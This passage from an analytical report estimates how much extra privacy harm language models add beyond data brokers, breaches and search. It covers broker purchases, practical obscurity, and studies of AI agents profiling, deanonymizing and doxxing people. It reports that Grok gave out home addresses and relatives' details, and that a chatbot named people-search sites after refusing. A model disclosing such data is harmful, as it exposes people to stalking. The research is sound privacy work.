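Notification laws provide indirect evidence. If warning people about a breach prevents some identity theft, the breach would otherwise have caused that theft. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version, which Schneier described in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, put the reduction at 2%, and a later draft put it at 5.7%. Bisogni and Asghari,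 with more years of data, found a 2.5% reduction in all identity theft, plus or minus 3%. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

Even a 2.5% reduction in identity theft, if real, could be a large share of the thefts that breaches cause. If breaches cause 11% of identity theft, as one survey suggested, the laws would be preventing about 23% of those thefts. The 11% is very uncertain because most victims don't know how the thief got their data. In the six survey waves that Alkarmi and colleagues pooled, about 4% of victims blamed a breach and 74% gave no answer, mostly because they didn't know.

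People who receive breach notices are more likely to be victims of identity theft. In the 2021 survey, 24% of victims had learned of a breach affecting their data in the past year, compared with 11% of other people, according to NCJA's *Bureau of Justice Statistics Releases Identity Theft Data*. Since about 9% of people were victims, roughly 18% of those notified were victims, compared with 8% of everyone else. Breaches probably don't explain the whole gap, because someone with many accounts gets more breach notices and has more accounts for thieves to misuse.

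Tracing individual breaches gives lower figures. Bisogni and Asghari cite a 2007 review in which the US Government Accountability Office examined 24 large breaches and conclusively linked only four to later fraud. A breach that the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed in 2005 affected about 163,000 people, and at least 750 of them became victims of identity theft. This rate, about 5 per thousand, is similar to the lower estimates for the three large breaches. Tracing misses any theft that nobody connects to the breach, so the true figures may be higher.

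### From breached records to model leaks

When a breach reaches criminals, 5 or 10 victims per thousand records is a reasonable rough estimate, though the evidence for it is poor. For identity theft, the rate for data extracted from a language model should usually be much lower. A breach gives the thief a mostly correct file in which each row lists one person's name, birth date and perhaps Social Security number, and he can try thousands of rows with the same script. Extraction gives him scattered details, often with no way to tell which are real, and an email address alone isn't enough to apply for a loan.

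A model trained on web text tends to expose people who are already easy to find, while most people in a hospital or bank breach had never put the exposed information on a web page.

However, a model leak is worse than a breach in some ways. After a breach, people who get a notice can freeze their credit, and banks can replace exposed cards, but people rarely find out that a chatbot has leaked their data. A model can also keep outputting the same phone number for as long as people use it, while a breach can be a single event.

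Breach studies also count only identity theft, so they are of little use for estimating stalking, harassment or blackmail. The number of victims per record is low in a breach because a thief with a million records will never use most of them, but a man who asks a chatbot for his former wife's address is much more likely to use the one record he wants.

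## What data brokers already sell

Data brokers sell home addresses legally, so the man looking for his former wife may not need a chatbot or a criminal forum to find her. These sales are part of the baseline, but brokers don't have data on everyone, and some of what they sell is wrong.

### What a Duke team bought

Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023), in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, tested how easily a stranger could buy data about American service members. The team worked at Duke University with funding from the US Military Academy at West Point. They searched 533 brokers' websites and found the word "military" more than 7,000 times. They then registered a web domain with a vague name, bought prepaid phones with cash to hide their identities, and contacted 12 brokers.

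Three of the 12 brokers sold the researchers data. The researchers dropped four others, whose data looked similar and who mostly wanted a nondisclosure agreement or a tax form first. The remaining five turned them away, stopped replying or couldn't supply what they wanted. The researchers then approached the same three sellers through a .asia domain with an internet address in Singapore, and all three sold to them again. In total, the researchers bought almost 50,000 records for a little over $10,000.

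Every record included a name, a postal address and an email address. The table shows what else came with them.

| Buyer's domain | Seller | People | Other contents | Price per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Broker 3 | 5,000 active-duty personnel | Branch or agency | $0.20 |
| US | Broker 3 | 5,000 friends and relatives | None | $0.20 |
| US | Broker 3 | 15,000 personnel | 15 health conditions | $0.22 |
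| US | Broker 4 | 5,000 active-duty personnel | Cell phone number | $0.125 |
| US | Broker 6 | 4,951 personnel around Washington | Income, credit rating, religion, politics | $0.21 |
| .asia | Broker 3 | 5,000 personnel and veterans | Cell phone number | $0.32 |
| .asia | Broker 4 | 5,000 personnel and veterans | Cell phone number, age, home value, interest in gambling | $0.12 |
| .asia | Broker 6 | 5,048 personnel and veterans around Washington and military bases | Children's ages, religion, ethnicity, credit rating | $0.25 |

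Price depended little on how sensitive the data was. Broker 3 charged 20 cents for a soldier's contact details and about 22 cents if health conditions were included. The most expensive of the eight lists contained only contact details. Volume mattered more, with Broker 6's basic price falling from 20 cents a record for 2,500 people to one cent for 1.5 million or more.

Another broker, from which the team bought nothing, quoted prices per record for extra details: 0.5 cents for a birth date, 1 cent for net worth and 1.5 cents for a credit rating. Sellers of stolen data rarely price single items, so Flare had to estimate those prices from bundles.

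The three sellers checked very little. Broker 4 wanted to verify the team's identity by phone, but said the team could skip this by paying by wire transfer instead of credit card. Broker 3 asked for a sample of the advertising the team planned to mail, but sold it the data anyway when the team said it wouldn't be contacting anyone. Broker 6 asked only for billing details. When the .asia buyers told Broker 4 they were doing market research, its salesperson suggested they take 100,000 records at once.

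Some brokers limited what they sold. Broker 6 refused to sell health data on members of the armed forces, and a location broker wouldn't sell data from around military bases, schools, hospitals or abortion clinics. But Broker 3 did sell health data on members of the armed forces, so a buyer refused by Broker 6 could still get it.

A criminal might have found it slightly harder to buy the data. The team gave Duke's address for billing, sent its wire transfers through the university and stated its affiliation on its .asia website, so a broker that looked into the buyers would have found a respectable institution. But Sherman and colleagues saw no sign that any broker looked at the website, and only Broker 4 asked about the billing address.

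*Death by a Thousand Cuts*, a report from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, builds on the Duke study with a catalog of 650,000 "audience segments" from 93 sellers. These are groups of people that an advertiser can pay to reach, such as people with large debts or customers of a particular military bank. The institute's researchers argue that anyone could cheaply get a list of, for example, recently divorced gun owners who drink too much. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they read the catalog but didn't buy from it, and paying to show someone an advertisement doesn't necessarily reveal who that person is. They also urge the Army not to "wait for a smoking gun", which suggests that they had no conclusive evidence.

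### A list and a lookup

The Duke prices are per record for someone buying thousands of records. One broker had a minimum order of $1,000. The buyer chooses a category, such as soldiers in Virginia, and gets whichever people the broker has in it. That would suit a scammer looking for veterans to defraud, but the man looking for his former wife could buy many such lists without finding her.

Data brokers have sold facts about people individually. *Emerging Markets for RFID Traces*, by Bauer, Fabian and colleagues, reproduces prices from May 2006 that an art project called SWIPE collected from nine brokers. An address cost $0.50, a birth date $2, a Social Security number $8, a cell phone number $10 and employment information $13. A published phone number cost $0.25 and an unpublished one $17.50.

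A buyer can call the person with either a published or an unpublished phone number, but the unpublished one cost 70 times as much, presumably because it wasn't in the phone book. A model that recited both numbers would leak the same type of data twice, but only the unpublished number would be hard for most people to find elsewhere.

The Duke team got a name, home address, email address and cell phone number for 12.5 cents, whereas a cell phone number alone cost $10 in 2006. Prices may have fallen a lot, but much of the difference probably comes from buying in bulk, so these figures can't establish a trend.

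### Health labels and health records

Another Duke researcher asked 37 brokers for data on people's mental health, and 11 agreed to supply it, according to The Hustle's *Your mental health data could be for sale*. Their prices ranged from $275 for 5,000 aggregated records, or 5.5 cents each, to $100,000 a year for a subscription. Thalen's *Data brokers are selling your mental health information* reports that some brokers were willing to sell lists of people with diagnoses such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The sales are legal because HIPAA, the health privacy law, doesn't protect information that people give to a wellness app. The report on this work, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (Kim, 2023), calls for a comprehensive federal privacy law or at least an extension of HIPAA.

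Security vendors put the price of a stolen health record at about $300, more than a thousand times what Broker 3 charged for its health data, but the two products are very different. Broker 3's records listed a name and address, with boxes checked for conditions such as migraines or asthma. A clinic's record can contain insurance numbers, test results and years of notes. If a model trained on a clinic's files revealed that a patient had depression, a broker might already have been selling that label, but it wouldn't have been selling what she told her therapist.

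### What brokers can't supply

None of the eight lists contained anything a person had written. The brokers offered hundreds of variables, including clothing size, air conditioning and gifts to charity, but Sherman and colleagues describe none that resemble an email or a doctor's note. The legal market therefore adds almost nothing to p₀ (the chance that someone gets the data without the model) for private messages, chatbot conversations and clinical notes.

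A given broker often lacks even contact details for the person a buyer wants. Broker 4 claimed to have records on 587,595 active-duty personnel, and Broker 6 claimed email addresses for 107,372. The United States has roughly 1.3 million active-duty personnel, so even if every entry were correct, these files would cover only about 45% and 8% of them. Another broker may have the missing person, but the buyer has to find out which one.

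The Duke team studied only data about people in the US, so their results don't show what a stranger could have bought about Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose number chatbots gave out. Brokers in Europe need a legal basis for handling such data, which probably limits what they sell. If so, an analyst who used an American value of p₀ for a European would underestimate the harm a model adds.

#### Wrong and outdated records

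Women made up 51% of Broker 6's list of active-duty personnel around Washington, but only about 17% of the US military as a whole. The list was also 72% Republican, compared with 34% of servicemembers in surveys. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the broker may have collected its data from one segment of the military. Many people on the list may also not have been in the military. Broker 3's active-duty list, for instance, included employees of the agency that runs airport security.

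The health data looks doubtful too. Eleven of the supposed military personnel were listed as having Alzheimer's disease, and one as having all 15 conditions, from asthma to osteoporosis. The researchers didn't contact anyone on the lists, so they couldn't check individual entries. The Army Cyber Institute says neither the Army nor the Defense Department has confirmed the accuracy of such data.

Only correct records should count toward p₀. If brokers have an address for 80% of people and a quarter of those addresses are out of date, a buyer gets the right one 60% of the time. The lower figure means a model could add more harm, but only if it is right where the brokers are wrong. For someone who has recently moved, the model will usually be less accurate than the brokers. One broker advertises monthly updates to its list of veterans, while a model has memorized nothing newer than its training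 text, which may include an old broker listing.

### Deletion in California

Until recently, few Californians had asked brokers to delete their data, although a 2018 law gave them the right to do so. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that about 150 of the roughly 570 brokers registered in the state received no deletion requests in the period covered by their latest disclosures.

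California's Delete Act lets residents ask every registered broker to delete their data with one request. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, launched its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on August 1. About 30% of brokers did so in the first week, according to White, in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 people had signed up by the start of October. Of these users, 99% had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% had data deleted by 100 or more. More than 650 brokers are registered, but for any given user, many won't have had a record.

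CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that DROP matches people to brokers' records by turning each identifier, such as an email address, into a scrambled code called a hash. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for identical codes, so they learn nothing about people they don't already have on file. But two spellings of a name usually produce different codes. A broker that has only someone's old email address and a misspelled name may find no match, report "record not found" and keep selling the record. If the identifiers match several people, the broker has to stop selling the data but may keep it.

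The law also exempts publicly available information, such as public records. This could be a serious gap for home addresses, because people-search sites take much of their material from public records. Someone could use DROP successfully and still find their address on one of these sites.

The platform has changed little for most people so far, since less than 2% of Californians use it. For those who do, deletion can increase the marginal harm of a model that has memorized their data. Suppose that brokers and other sources give a stalker a 90% chance of finding a woman's address, and that deletion cuts this to 60%. If a model gives the right address 20% of the time, independently of the other sources, it adds 2 percentage points to his chance before deletion and 8 after. Deletion still makes the woman much safer, because his total chance falls from 92% to 68%, but a DROP request doesn't remove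 a copy of her address from the model's parameters.

California has since tightened its rules. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a new law that makes brokers check DROP every 30 days instead of every 45 and requires state officials to tell judges and elected officials about it. From January 1, 2027, Californians will also be able to make businesses delete data obtained from third parties, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). But the governor vetoed a bill to restrict sales of location, biometric and other sensitive data, calling its categorical ban "a step too far" (Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*).

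### Federal rules

Congress has passed no general privacy law that would do the same nationwide. A Republican-led proposal was still a draft when a House panel argued over it in June 2026 (Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*). That month, House negotiators agreed to include data broker provisions in a children's internet safety bill (Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026)). The House then passed a children's privacy and safety bill, apparently the same one, but key senators had already come out against it (Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*).

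Existing federal rules mostly protect particular groups or exclude particular buyers. In 2024 Congress barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies they control. That ban wouldn't automatically cover a buyer who seemed to be in Singapore, as the Duke team did. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to regulate many brokers in the same way as credit bureaus, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

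Data that brokers collect legally can also end up with criminals. The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026) reports a congressional estimate that breaches at brokers have cost consumers $20 billion in identity theft. Any such total must be rough, because little is known about the number of victims per breached record. After the investigation, major brokers promised to make opting out easier.

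### When the buyer wants one person

Broker prices don't depend on what the buyer intends to do with the data. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, one of the nine firms in the 2006 price list, $45 for Amy Boyer's Social Security number and $109 for the address of her workplace in New Hampshire. That October he drove there, shot her dead as she left work, then killed himself. Her mother sued the company, and the New Hampshire Supreme Court described the purchases in its 2003 opinion in *Remsburg v. Docusearch*.

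According to the opinion, Youens already had Boyer's home address and gave it to Docusearch. Docusearch's subcontractor got her workplace by lying to her on the phone. Youens ordered the information twice and waited more than a month for it, which suggests that he had no easy alternative, although he might have found it himself because he knew where she lived. The court held that a company selling such information must take reasonable care not to put the person at risk, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

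Sherman and colleagues mention a case in which buying data probably made more difference, because a search engine couldn't have provided the same records. A nonprofit bought location data, apparently from apps such as the gay dating app Grindr, and used it to identify a closeted priest, follow his movements and out him.

The evidence is thinner for the attack on the family of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey. In July 2020 a lawyer who had been involved in a case before her came to her home posing as a delivery driver, killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and seriously wounded her husband. Salas has said that the man compiled a dossier on her family and that judges' addresses were readily available online. He killed himself, so no criminal trial established where he got her address. The FBI also linked him to the killing of another lawyer in California eight days earlier. Someone that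 determined would probably have found her address even if one website had removed it.

The Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act of 2022 bans data brokers from knowingly selling federal judges' home addresses and lets judges demand that websites remove those addresses.

In June 2025 a gunman disguised as a police officer killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband, and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife. Federal prosecutors charged Vance Boelter with the shootings. In an affidavit, an FBI agent described notebooks from Boelter's car that named more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name. The notebooks also listed 11 services for finding people's addresses and other personal details.

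The notebooks are strong evidence that the gunman was interested in people-search sites, but they don't prove that he got either family's address from one. The New York Times reported at the time that Hortman's address was on her campaign website and Hoffman's was on his legislative page. For these two victims, p₀ was probably close to 1 even without data brokers. People-search sites may have mattered more for the rest of the list, because finding dozens of addresses takes much longer if someone has to hunt for each one separately.

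## How search tools and AI agents lower the cost of finding people

Someone's address can be public and still take an afternoon to find. That effort deters anyone who would give up after ten minutes, so a tool that finds the address in ten seconds can add harm even though it reveals nothing secret. This is the strongest objection to the defense that leaked data was "already available". Its weight depends on how much time, money, skill and risk it takes to find a piece of information about someone, and on how many people this has deterred.

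### Practical obscurity

The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1989. Journalists had asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four brothers whose family company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI released the dead brothers' records but withheld the survivor's. An appeals court sided with the journalists, partly because the public could already get each entry somewhere in the local justice system.

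The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1989) describes the Court's observation that nobody would have needed the Freedom of Information Act to get the entries if they had really been freely available. This amounts to estimating p₀ (the chance that someone gets the data anyway) from people's behavior. News organizations spent years in court over the file, which suggests that they couldn't easily assemble it from local records.

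The Court used the term "practical obscurity" for what the surviving brother stood to lose. Schulz's *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* explains that details in court records can be so hard to locate that a person has a legal interest in keeping a collection of them private. *Why Justice Stevens’ fraught relationship with the First Amendment still reverberates* reports that Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, distinguished "scattered disclosure" of the entries from release of the whole rap sheet.

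The ruling interprets one statute and binds federal agencies, so it doesn't give anyone a claim against a chatbot company. But the Court also held that an agency must ignore who is asking and why, which the department sums up as "disclosure to one is disclosure to all". Chatbots are in a similar position because they usually can't tell whether the person asking for an address is an old friend or a stalker, so a developer has to consider everyone who might ask.

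Obscurity protects people from curious neighbors, but it can also shield a contractor from reporters who have good reason to investigate him. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, calls the Court's language about compiled public records "alarming" and reports that several state courts have since used it to treat databases differently from paper files.

### Contextual integrity and joined facts

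Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, argued on philosophical grounds that the effort needed to find personal information matters to privacy. People who wanted a public record once had to go to a courthouse or motor vehicle office, find the file, and copy it by hand. She called this effort "de facto protection" and concluded that computerized records are much more public than paper ones, even if the law hasn't changed.

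Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Wallace and colleagues applied to Peter's phone number, holds that each setting has norms about what information belongs there. A patient tells a doctor about her symptoms and a loan officer about her debts, but would object if the two shared what she told them. A later version of the theory, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), requires both the gathering and the sharing of information to follow the norms of the setting it came from.

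This gives her an answer to the claim that people who expose information in public have consented to its use. She asks what they consented to. Supermarket shoppers let other shoppers see what is in their carts, but they haven't agreed to let a company record the contents and sell that record to others, who may use it to predict and influence what the shoppers do.

A critic could reply that such norms are only habits and that people will get used to new ones, and there is some evidence for this. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a set of discs with profiles of about 120 million Americans, then canceled it after some 30,000 letters of protest. Nissenbaum observed that by 1998 ordinary data collection had gone far beyond what Lotus and Equifax had planned. She accepts that a norm needs a better defense than custom, and argues that these norms protect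 people's autonomy and their ability to have different relationships with different people. That seems right for many of these norms, but it doesn't show how many people a given violation will hurt.

Her point about aggregation, the joining of scattered facts, is easier to connect to an estimate of harm. She imagines a man going about his day in public. One person notices his blue polo shirt and another sees him buy three cases of wine. A third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. None of them learns much, but someone with all four observations knows a good deal about him and can infer more.

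A joined profile has its own p₀, which can be low even when each fact is easy to find. If a seeker needs five facts and has an independent 90% chance of finding each, he has only a 59% chance of finding all five. A tool that raises the chance for each fact to 99% raises the chance of finding all five to 95%. An analyst who looked at the facts one by one would see only a 9-point improvement for each, although the chance of completing the profile rose by 36 percentage points.

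### Who starts looking when it gets easier

Dangerous people will often persist through a slow or difficult search. A stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer in 1989 after tracing her through drivers' records. Liam Youens waited more than a month for Amy Boyer's workplace address. A faster tool would have saved both men time, but it might not have changed what they did.

This reply covers only people who were already looking. Suppose ten determined people in a city each want someone's address. Without a chatbot, 90% of them find it; with one, 95% do, and 20% of those who find it misuse it. The chatbot then adds 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 misuses. Suppose also that 200 people with a passing grudge would not have searched without a chatbot, but now type in a name. If 30% of them get the right address and 1% of those misuse it, they add 200 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.6 misuses, six times as many as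 the determined group. If only 0.1% of those who get the address misuse it, they add 0.06, fewer than the determined group.

The argument therefore depends on how often casual seekers do something harmful, which none of the experiments below measures. Most are probably curious about a date or an old classmate. But someone who is furious may calm down before he finishes a manual search, and a chatbot removes that delay.

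Finding people also takes skill. Mireshghallah and Li expect AI agents to let people with no technical ability dig up sensitive details for stalking, impersonation or doxxing (publishing someone's personal data to expose them to harassment). They add that harmless-looking facts can help a thief answer an account's security questions. Faster searches matter more to a scammer who wants thousands of targets than to a stalker, who can easily spend an hour on one person.

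### Profiles of people who agreed to be searched

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stranger could learn about someone from their name and main affiliation. The targets were 30 first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. The team tested human experts, commercial chatbots and an agent it had built for the task, then checked the resulting facts by hand. The table shows some of the results.

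| System | Refused | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, no search | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 14 seconds |
| GPT-4o, no search | 10% | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 70% | 3.3 | 6.7% | 24 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3, with search | 0% | 6.0 | 2.8% | 26 seconds |
| GPT-4o, with search | 0% | 7.6 | 70.6% | 13 seconds |
| Team's agent, using GPT-4o | 30% | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
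| Team's agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | Not applicable | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Two other models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Qwen3 Coder, also got nothing right without search, but they refused 70% and 97% of the requests, so their zeros are weak evidence of how much they had memorized. The zeros for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o are more informative because those models answered nearly every time and produced well over 150 supposed facts between them, none correct. Chen and colleagues counted a fact only if it was true and explicitly tied to the target, which may have excluded lucky guesses about gender or language of the kind GPT-4o makes from a name. Retrieval supplied almost everything in the successful profiles.

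Even with web search, three of the five ordinary chatbots tested got fewer than 10% of their facts right. A user who chose one of those three would have received a mostly false profile with no obvious sign that it was wrong.

The agent using Gemini found six times as many facts as the human experts, for less than $3 a person, but took slightly longer. (The paper's summary gives a time of within 10 minutes per profile, which fits the GPT-4o version.) It also used fewer pages, about 13 per person against the experts' 15. Much of its advantage must therefore have come from recording more details per page, and the experts may have left out details they thought trivial. But the agent found a valid photograph far more often, in 83% of cases against 40%.

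Eighteen minutes would hardly deter someone fixated on one person, so the time saved matters more to people who lack the experts' skills or have many targets. Most of what the agent found was also fairly harmless. The largest categories were accomplishments and online accounts, and many of the sources were university and academic websites.

Chen and colleagues chose academics as a near-worst case, since their work leaves an unusually large public record. A second test used 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, now running on GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts on each volunteer, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them as correct. People who volunteer for a privacy audit may not be typical either, but the result suggests the method doesn't depend on a list of publications.

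The agent combined posts from one volunteer's public account about hobbies and worked out the person's weekly travel between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post contained any of these facts. A people-search site might have sold the family's address, but probably not the days when the volunteer would be there.

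In a separate survey, 60 people rated this kind of combined inference as more invasive than finding details someone had stated openly. They were split on whether looking into public information violates privacy at all. Both answers make sense if people object to the finished profile.

Some of the volunteers also used the audit to get the original pages taken down, which makes later searches for these volunteers less likely to succeed with any tool.

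### Putting names to anonymous accounts

It is harder to judge whether anonymous writing counts as "already available", because the text is public but the author's name is missing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly declined to guess. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

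Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on real anonymous material. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of these discussed the scientist's past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the matches correct, though they had no record of the scientists' real identities to confirm this.

The 67% figure is probably far too high for an ordinary anonymous account because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link their real names to an account have little reason to watch what they post. People who write more are also much easier to match. One test matched Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films. With 90% of its matches correct, the system linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

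A searcher on the open internet also doesn't know whether the person he wants is among the candidates at all. Let π be the share of accounts that have a true match among the candidates, t the share of those that the system matches correctly, and w the share it matches wrongly. Let f be the share of accounts without a true match for which it names somebody anyway. Then the share of its matches that are correct is

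π·t / (π·t + π·w + (1 − π)·f)

When π is small, even a tiny f can produce more wrong matches than right ones, and a wrong match could lead a mob to target a stranger. Lermen and colleagues report that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, one version of their system would still find 9% of the matchable accounts, and 90% of its matches would be correct. That requires an f of about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. If f were really one in 10,000, a test of that size would show no errors more often than not, yet about 92% of the system's matches would be wrong. The 9% figure is therefore much less certain than the results for Hacker News.

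Lermen and colleagues argue that models mostly reduce the cost of identifying people, since a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. They conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under a pseudonym. It may never have done much to protect a single valuable target, because a government or a rich litigant could hire an investigator. The change is greatest at scale. If an investigator needs two hours per account, 10,000 accounts take about ten years of full-time work. An agent that costs $1 to $4 per account could attempt them all for $10,000 to $40,000. The people newly able to do this include criminals planning personalized scams and officials looking for dissidents. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and others in which AI agents researched people online and wrote them phishing emails, which drew as many clicks as emails by human experts.

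It isn't clear how much of the matching relied on memory. Models have probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit, and could in principle recognize an author's posts. Lermen and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason improved its matches, which suggests that they didn't come from memory alone.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, separated the two more directly. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, and asked newer models to name the person behind each one. Without web access, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified between 15% and 28% of the people. The best systems with search identified 47% to 48%, and search improved the results of all four models that the researchers tested with and without it.

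Memory therefore contributed much more here than in *Profiling for Pennies*. The models are newer, and the people had promoted themselves online, so more pages in the training text probably described them. Wen and Li removed the original Reddit forum from the search results but couldn't remove it from the models' training, so some of the models may have memorized the posts the interviews drew on.

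Search also made the answers more useful to an attacker. With search, Kimi K3 offered a name with high confidence for 39% of interviews. Without it, that share fell to 12%, although more than 93% of the confident answers were still right. For the six strongest systems with search, 89% to 97% of confident answers were right. An attacker can therefore discard the low-confidence names and keep most of the correct ones. People who extract memorized phone numbers have no comparably reliable way to tell which are correct.

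Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, including the scientists', and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They may have missed some, since nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, but the gap between 3.4% and 48% is a good reason not to apply the artificial results to ordinary people. In another test, instructions to protect privacy cut the models' success rate from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses where the model withheld the name, the search had already found it, so a user who could see the search results might not need the model to state it.

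### Grok and home addresses

The clearest public case of a chatbot giving out private addresses involved Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025), Harrison Dupré reported on a test in which the news site Futurism gave Grok's free version the names of 33 people who weren't public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok returned a correct current home address for ten, an old one for seven and a work address for four. In about a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused once. It also frequently gave phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives without being asked.

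Someone using Grok this way would have got the right home address about 30% of the time. With only 33 names, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 17% to 47%, even if the sample were random. The wrong answers matter too, because a violent man with a list of five people who share a name may visit all of them.

Retrieval seems to have supplied at least some of the data. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that some of the addresses are credited to a data broker in Futurism's screenshots. Grok could therefore give out an address it had never memorized.

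Anyone could have gone to the broker, but Harrison Dupré says people-search sites are cluttered and hard to use, while Grok combined them with social media profiles, workplace pages and school records. Grok plausibly made searching easier, but Futurism didn't run the same 33 names through a search engine or a people-search site, so it is unclear how many of the ten addresses a patient amateur would have found in, say, half an hour.

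ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests, so Grok's behavior was a product choice, not an unavoidable result of connecting a model to the web. Refusals aren't fully reliable, however, since ChatGPT gave Novak his former address. xAI's terms of service prohibit using Grok to violate someone's privacy, and the company didn't respond to Futurism's request for comment. The OECD lists the case in its AI incident monitor as *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*. Harrison Dupré reported no instance of anyone using an address from Grok to find and hurt someone.

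Sherman, who also led the Duke study of data brokers, was writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. He argues that chatbots amplify the harm brokers do. Chatbots can pass on a broker's data directly, as Grok apparently did, or tell users where to look. Their makers also lobby for the freedom to scrape public records, which people-search sites depend on.

Sherman's evidence is strongest on chatbots that disclose personal data directly. To test whether they also tell users where to look, he asked several chatbots for "someone's home address" without naming anyone, and all refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find one. Gemini immediately named specific people-search sites, while ChatGPT described them in general terms and named some when he asked again. Sherman concedes that a search engine would also lead people to these sites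 and that the brokers are responsible for selling the data. A chatbot that only names a well-known website probably adds very little harm, and far less than one that gives the address.

In discussing lobbying, Sherman contrasts a paper record in a government office with a digital one that a stalker can buy knowing little more than the victim's name, much as Nissenbaum does. If he is right, brokers had already removed most of the work of finding American home addresses before chatbots arrived, and Grok reduced the work that remained.

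Search tools inside closed platforms could do more harm, because outside search engines and brokers may not have the data. Mireshghallah and Li describe an AI search feature on Weibo, a Chinese social network with 256 million daily users, that retrieves and summarizes people's posts. In April 2025, users discovered that searching for someone's account name could bring up personal details, and some suspected that the feature drew on private posts as well. The feature saved strangers from scrolling through years of public posts, and if it did use private ones, it also gave strangers information they could not otherwise have found.

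## Calculating the extra harm for different kinds of data

The formula for marginal harm, ΔH = (N₁·p₁ − N₀·p₀)·m·L, can rank kinds of data by how much harm a leak would add. N is the number of people looking for the data and p is their chance of getting it, with the leak (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0). The other inputs are the chance that someone who gets the data misuses it (m) and the victim's loss (L). In each case below, at least two of the inputs are guesses, so only large differences between the results mean much.

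Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) set a precedent for calculating with guesses in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimated the harm that AI adds to cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the same product for a world without AI. They stated that the parameter values were their own priors and identified which conclusions held when those values changed. They gave no figure for biological weapons because there was too little evidence.

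### Four leaks at the same extraction rate

Consider four people whose personal data a language model could leak. A plumber lists his phone number on his website. An office worker's Social Security number was in a breach file that a developer scraped. A woman who has left a violent husband hides her new address, but it has ended up in a model's training text. A patient has HIV, which is recorded in the notes a clinic used to fine-tune a model.

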